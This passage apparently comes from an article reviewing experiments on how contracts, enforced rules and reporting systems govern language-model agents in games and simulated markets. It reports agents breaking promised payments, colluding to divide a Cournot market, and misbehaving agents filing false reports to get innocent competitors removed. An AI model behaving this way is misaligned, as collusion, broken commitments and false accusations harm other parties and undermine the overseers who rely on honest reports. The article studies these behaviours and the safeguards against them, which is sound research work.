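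Across six models, players failed to make 32% of the promised payments. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small model from Alibaba. Not all of these failures were cheating, because a player could run out of the right chips. Still, Haiku's record shows that some models keep nearly all their promises in a game like this with no penalty for breaking them.

When the players agreed on a contract written in code, the software transferred the chip as soon as the partner tried to enter the agreed square. A player without the necessary chip immediately scored zero. The contract therefore prevented most breaches and punished the rest. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time with such a contract and 61% without one.

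Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract, with both players finishing only 46% of the time. The cause seems to be that players with these contracts arranged too few further trades, rather than any vagueness in the terms, which a judge had to interpret during the game. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two players together needed four chips from each other, so they had to arrange the rest during the game. Players with a contract in code proposed 3.0 of these further trades per game, compared with 1.4 for players with a contract in ordinary language, who often declined further trades because, they said, they already had a contract.

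These comparisons use only one game per board and contract type for five of the six models. No model played against a different one. The comparisons vary whether a promise is binding and how the players write it down, but the players always know who promised what.

*Institutional AI* (2026) compares a stated rule with an enforced one in a setting where cooperation harms others. Language models run firms in a Cournot market, where each firm decides how much to produce. The firms can collude by dividing the market so that each faces less competition. In the first version, nobody governs the firms. In the second, their instructions prohibit collusion. The third enforces published, machine-readable rules while the market runs and keeps a log that nobody can rewrite.

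Enforcement reduced market division compared with both other versions. This fits the argument that a bare promise doesn't change an agent's payoffs, since a prohibition in a prompt doesn't change them either. But the enforced version adds both a public record and consequences, so this comparison, like the students' experiment, can't separate their effects.

The paper measures collusion by how far the firms specialise and how concentrated the market becomes. A regulator using this measure wouldn't have to find an agreement between the firms. But firms may also specialise because each is better at making one product, so the regulator would need to know how they would behave under honest competition.

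### Rules that agents write for themselves

In these experiments, the researchers mostly designed the enforcement. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, examined what happens when models write their own rules. Six agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, played a game like the students', in which an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another. Some groups proposed rules and voted on them every ten rounds. Others received fixed rules that a search program had found by testing many alternatives.

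The search program produced rules that told agents to contribute everything and to pay to punish anyone who didn't. Groups with these rules scored 0.47 on a measure that combines productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.38 for groups that deliberated and wrote their own. In 30 runs, the deliberating groups never proposed paying to punish one another, according to Niranjani and colleagues.

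Only ten of those runs used the game that offered this kind of punishment. The others took place in either a simulated world where agents gathered resources or a trading market. One of the deliberating groups' rules imposed a 5% penalty on contributions below a threshold, so they weren't against all penalties, but they never proposed that individual agents should pay to punish others.

Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to impose sanctions on its own members, but their agents may have held back because punishing others put their own survival at risk. An overseer eliminated the poorest agent every ten rounds, and punishment used up tokens. The students in Zurich faced no such risk, and they were deciding whether to punish somebody who had just contributed too little, rather than whether to adopt a rule. The two experiments therefore don't show that models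 are less willing than people to punish.

The rules with punishment did worse when circumstances changed. In another test, the shared pool shrank by a quarter before the agents divided it, so contributing destroyed value. Agents with the fixed rules still had to contribute everything and punish those who didn't. They scored 0.48, while the deliberating groups, which could see that contributing was no longer worthwhile, scored 0.54. Sandholm and Lesser's contracts address the same problem by letting either party pay to withdraw.

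### When agents accuse the innocent

Many markets will have to rely on participants to report violations, and participants may lie. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated marketing agents competing for attention, chatbots competing for users, and fishing companies sharing a lake. Half of the agents in each simulation were inclined to misbehave, because the researchers had either trained them on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations or instructed them to win by any means. Some of the instructed agents were also encouraged to misuse the reporting system.

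Under the simplest system, any report removed the accused agent from the market. Misbehaving agents used false reports to remove competitors that had done nothing wrong. In the marketing and chatbot simulations with bad agents trained on harmful data, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained these bad agents to make false reports. In terms of the deterrence inequality, the detection gap was close to zero, so even the threat of removal gave agents little reason to behave well.

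The same agents' reports were mostly accurate in the fishing simulation. A company that overfishes leaves less for everyone else, so an agent gains by reporting the real offender. In the other two simulations, an agent gained when any competitor was removed, guilty or innocent.

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five ways of handling reports in 12 settings, combining the three simulations with four kinds of misbehaving agents. A system scores 1 if it does no better than removing agents at random, and higher if it removes violators while sparing others.

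| What happens after a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| The system removes the accused | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| A small language model checks the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| The same check, but a rejected report removes the accuser | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Reports count according to the accuser's record | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| The same, but false reports count increasingly heavily | 1.77 | 4.47 |

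Removing accusers worked very well against agents that made many false reports, but it also removed honest agents who made a mistake. The last system was the best in only four settings, but it came second in another seven and never did badly. An operator who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would have good reason to choose it.

The last two systems give each agent's reports a weight, which starts at 2/3. Under the simpler one, the weight is

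**(2 + confirmed reports) ÷ (3 + confirmed reports + rejected reports)**

The system checks the reports against an agent once their combined weight reaches 2/3. An agent could keep some influence under this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. The escalating version prevents this by making each rejected report count for more than the last. The table shows the weights when the first rejected report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on.

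| An agent's reports so far | Simple weight | Escalating weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 9 confirmed, 1 rejected | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 10 confirmed, 20 rejected | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 90 confirmed, 10 rejected | 0.89 | 0.36 |

The last two rows show that, with escalation, an agent that mostly lies loses nearly all its influence. But an honest agent that is wrong one time in ten also loses influence as its mistakes accumulate, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, so they would show little of this problem. A market that used the system for years would probably have to disregard old mistakes.

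This study tests measurement more directly than the others because the penalty is always removal and only the handling of evidence changes. But the scores are based on which agents each system removed, so they don't show whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better.

### Finding the culprit in a large group

In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, Alqithami (2025) measured attribution itself in simulated groups of 10 to 100 agents, with one further test of up to 500. The agents were programs that learned by trial and error from rewards, not language models. They either shared a limited resource or contributed to a public good. An accountability system recorded their actions, raised an alarm when their behaviour shifted, estimated which agents were responsible and then intervened.

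In some runs, 5% or 10% of the agents turned hostile after 200 of the 2,000 steps. With 10% hostile, the agent that the system ranked as most responsible was hostile 97% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. The 97% figure excludes cases in which the system produced no score. The simulation also assumed a truthful log and left out the digital signatures that would protect the log in practice.

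The median delay before an alarm was 71 steps, and the middle half of the delays fell between 39 and 177. Another part of the paper gives a median of 9 steps without explaining the difference. Delay matters because an agent that gains 1 per step has gained 71 by the time an alarm comes 71 steps later, so a penalty must be at least 71 to deter it.

The system reduced violations in 96% of the 324 settings, but the median reduction was only 11.9%. Alqithami switched parts of the system on and off to find out which ones mattered. The next table gives the results for 50 non-hostile agents sharing a resource. The violation rate is the paper's measure of how much conduct breaks the rule.

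| Version | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| No accountability system | 0.754 |
| Detection only | 0.754 |
| Extra penalties only | 0.754 |
| Full system without attribution | 0.754 |
| Direct changes to the agents' decision rules only | 0.627 |
| Full system | 0.626 |
| Hard limit on what agents can take | 0.000 |

The extra penalties had no visible effect, although Alqithami concludes that local penalties are enough to control violations. Even the agents without an accountability system received a small penalty for each violation. Either the penalties were too small to outweigh the gain from a violation, or the agents hadn't learned to respond to them. Nearly all of the improvement came from preventing violations by changing how the agents made decisions, which a marketplace usually couldn't do to a program someone else owns.

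Without attribution, the improvement disappeared, presumably because the system could no longer identify which agents to change. The hard limit needed no attribution and, by design, eliminated violations. The agents' total earnings were also highest under the hard limit.

### What the researchers varied and what they assumed

| Study | What changed | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter | The power to punish, together with sight of each contribution | Contributions shown without error |
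| Tewolde and colleagues | What makes defection costly | Known identities and exact records |
| *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* | Whether promises bind, and whether the contract is in code | Two known players |
| *Institutional AI* | No rule, a stated rule or an enforced rule | The kind of market |
| Niranjani and colleagues | Who writes the rules | Known identities and exact records |
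| Ye and Steinhardt | How the system checks and weighs reports | Known identities, and removal as the penalty |
| Alqithami | Detection, attribution and intervention | A truthful log |

Most of these studies vary the penalty for a violation or the rules for imposing it. Violations are usually easy to attribute because each agent has one identity that it can't abandon, unlike agents in an open registry. The models in the reputation games cooperated little even with exact records, so there is no reason to expect more cooperation when agents can fake the records.

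### From simulated points to deployed agents

A language model in an experiment doesn't own the points it wins, and tries to win them because the researchers have told it to. Its cooperation under a contract shows that it can recognise a penalty and take it into account when it has a goal that the penalty affects. A deployed program may have no such goal, as when Rose told hers only to find the lowest price.

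Models also don't always respond to incentives in the direction theory predicts. When Tewolde and colleagues lowered the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, reputation produced more cooperation, although cheating should have become more attractive. They have no firm explanation for this result. An operator who sets a deposit at exactly the calculated minimum is therefore relying on a calculation that the agents may not make.

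Results for one model may not apply to another. GPT-4o often cooperated where newer models defected, and the share of broken promises on the board ranged from 1% to 94%. A sanction could stop working after a developer updates the model, even if the market's rules stay the same.

The models might also do worse in less familiar settings. They did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this may be because the game is simple or because it appears so often in the models' training text. A model could have learned from that text how to respond to a penalty in a famous game without being able to do so under an unfamiliar delivery contract.
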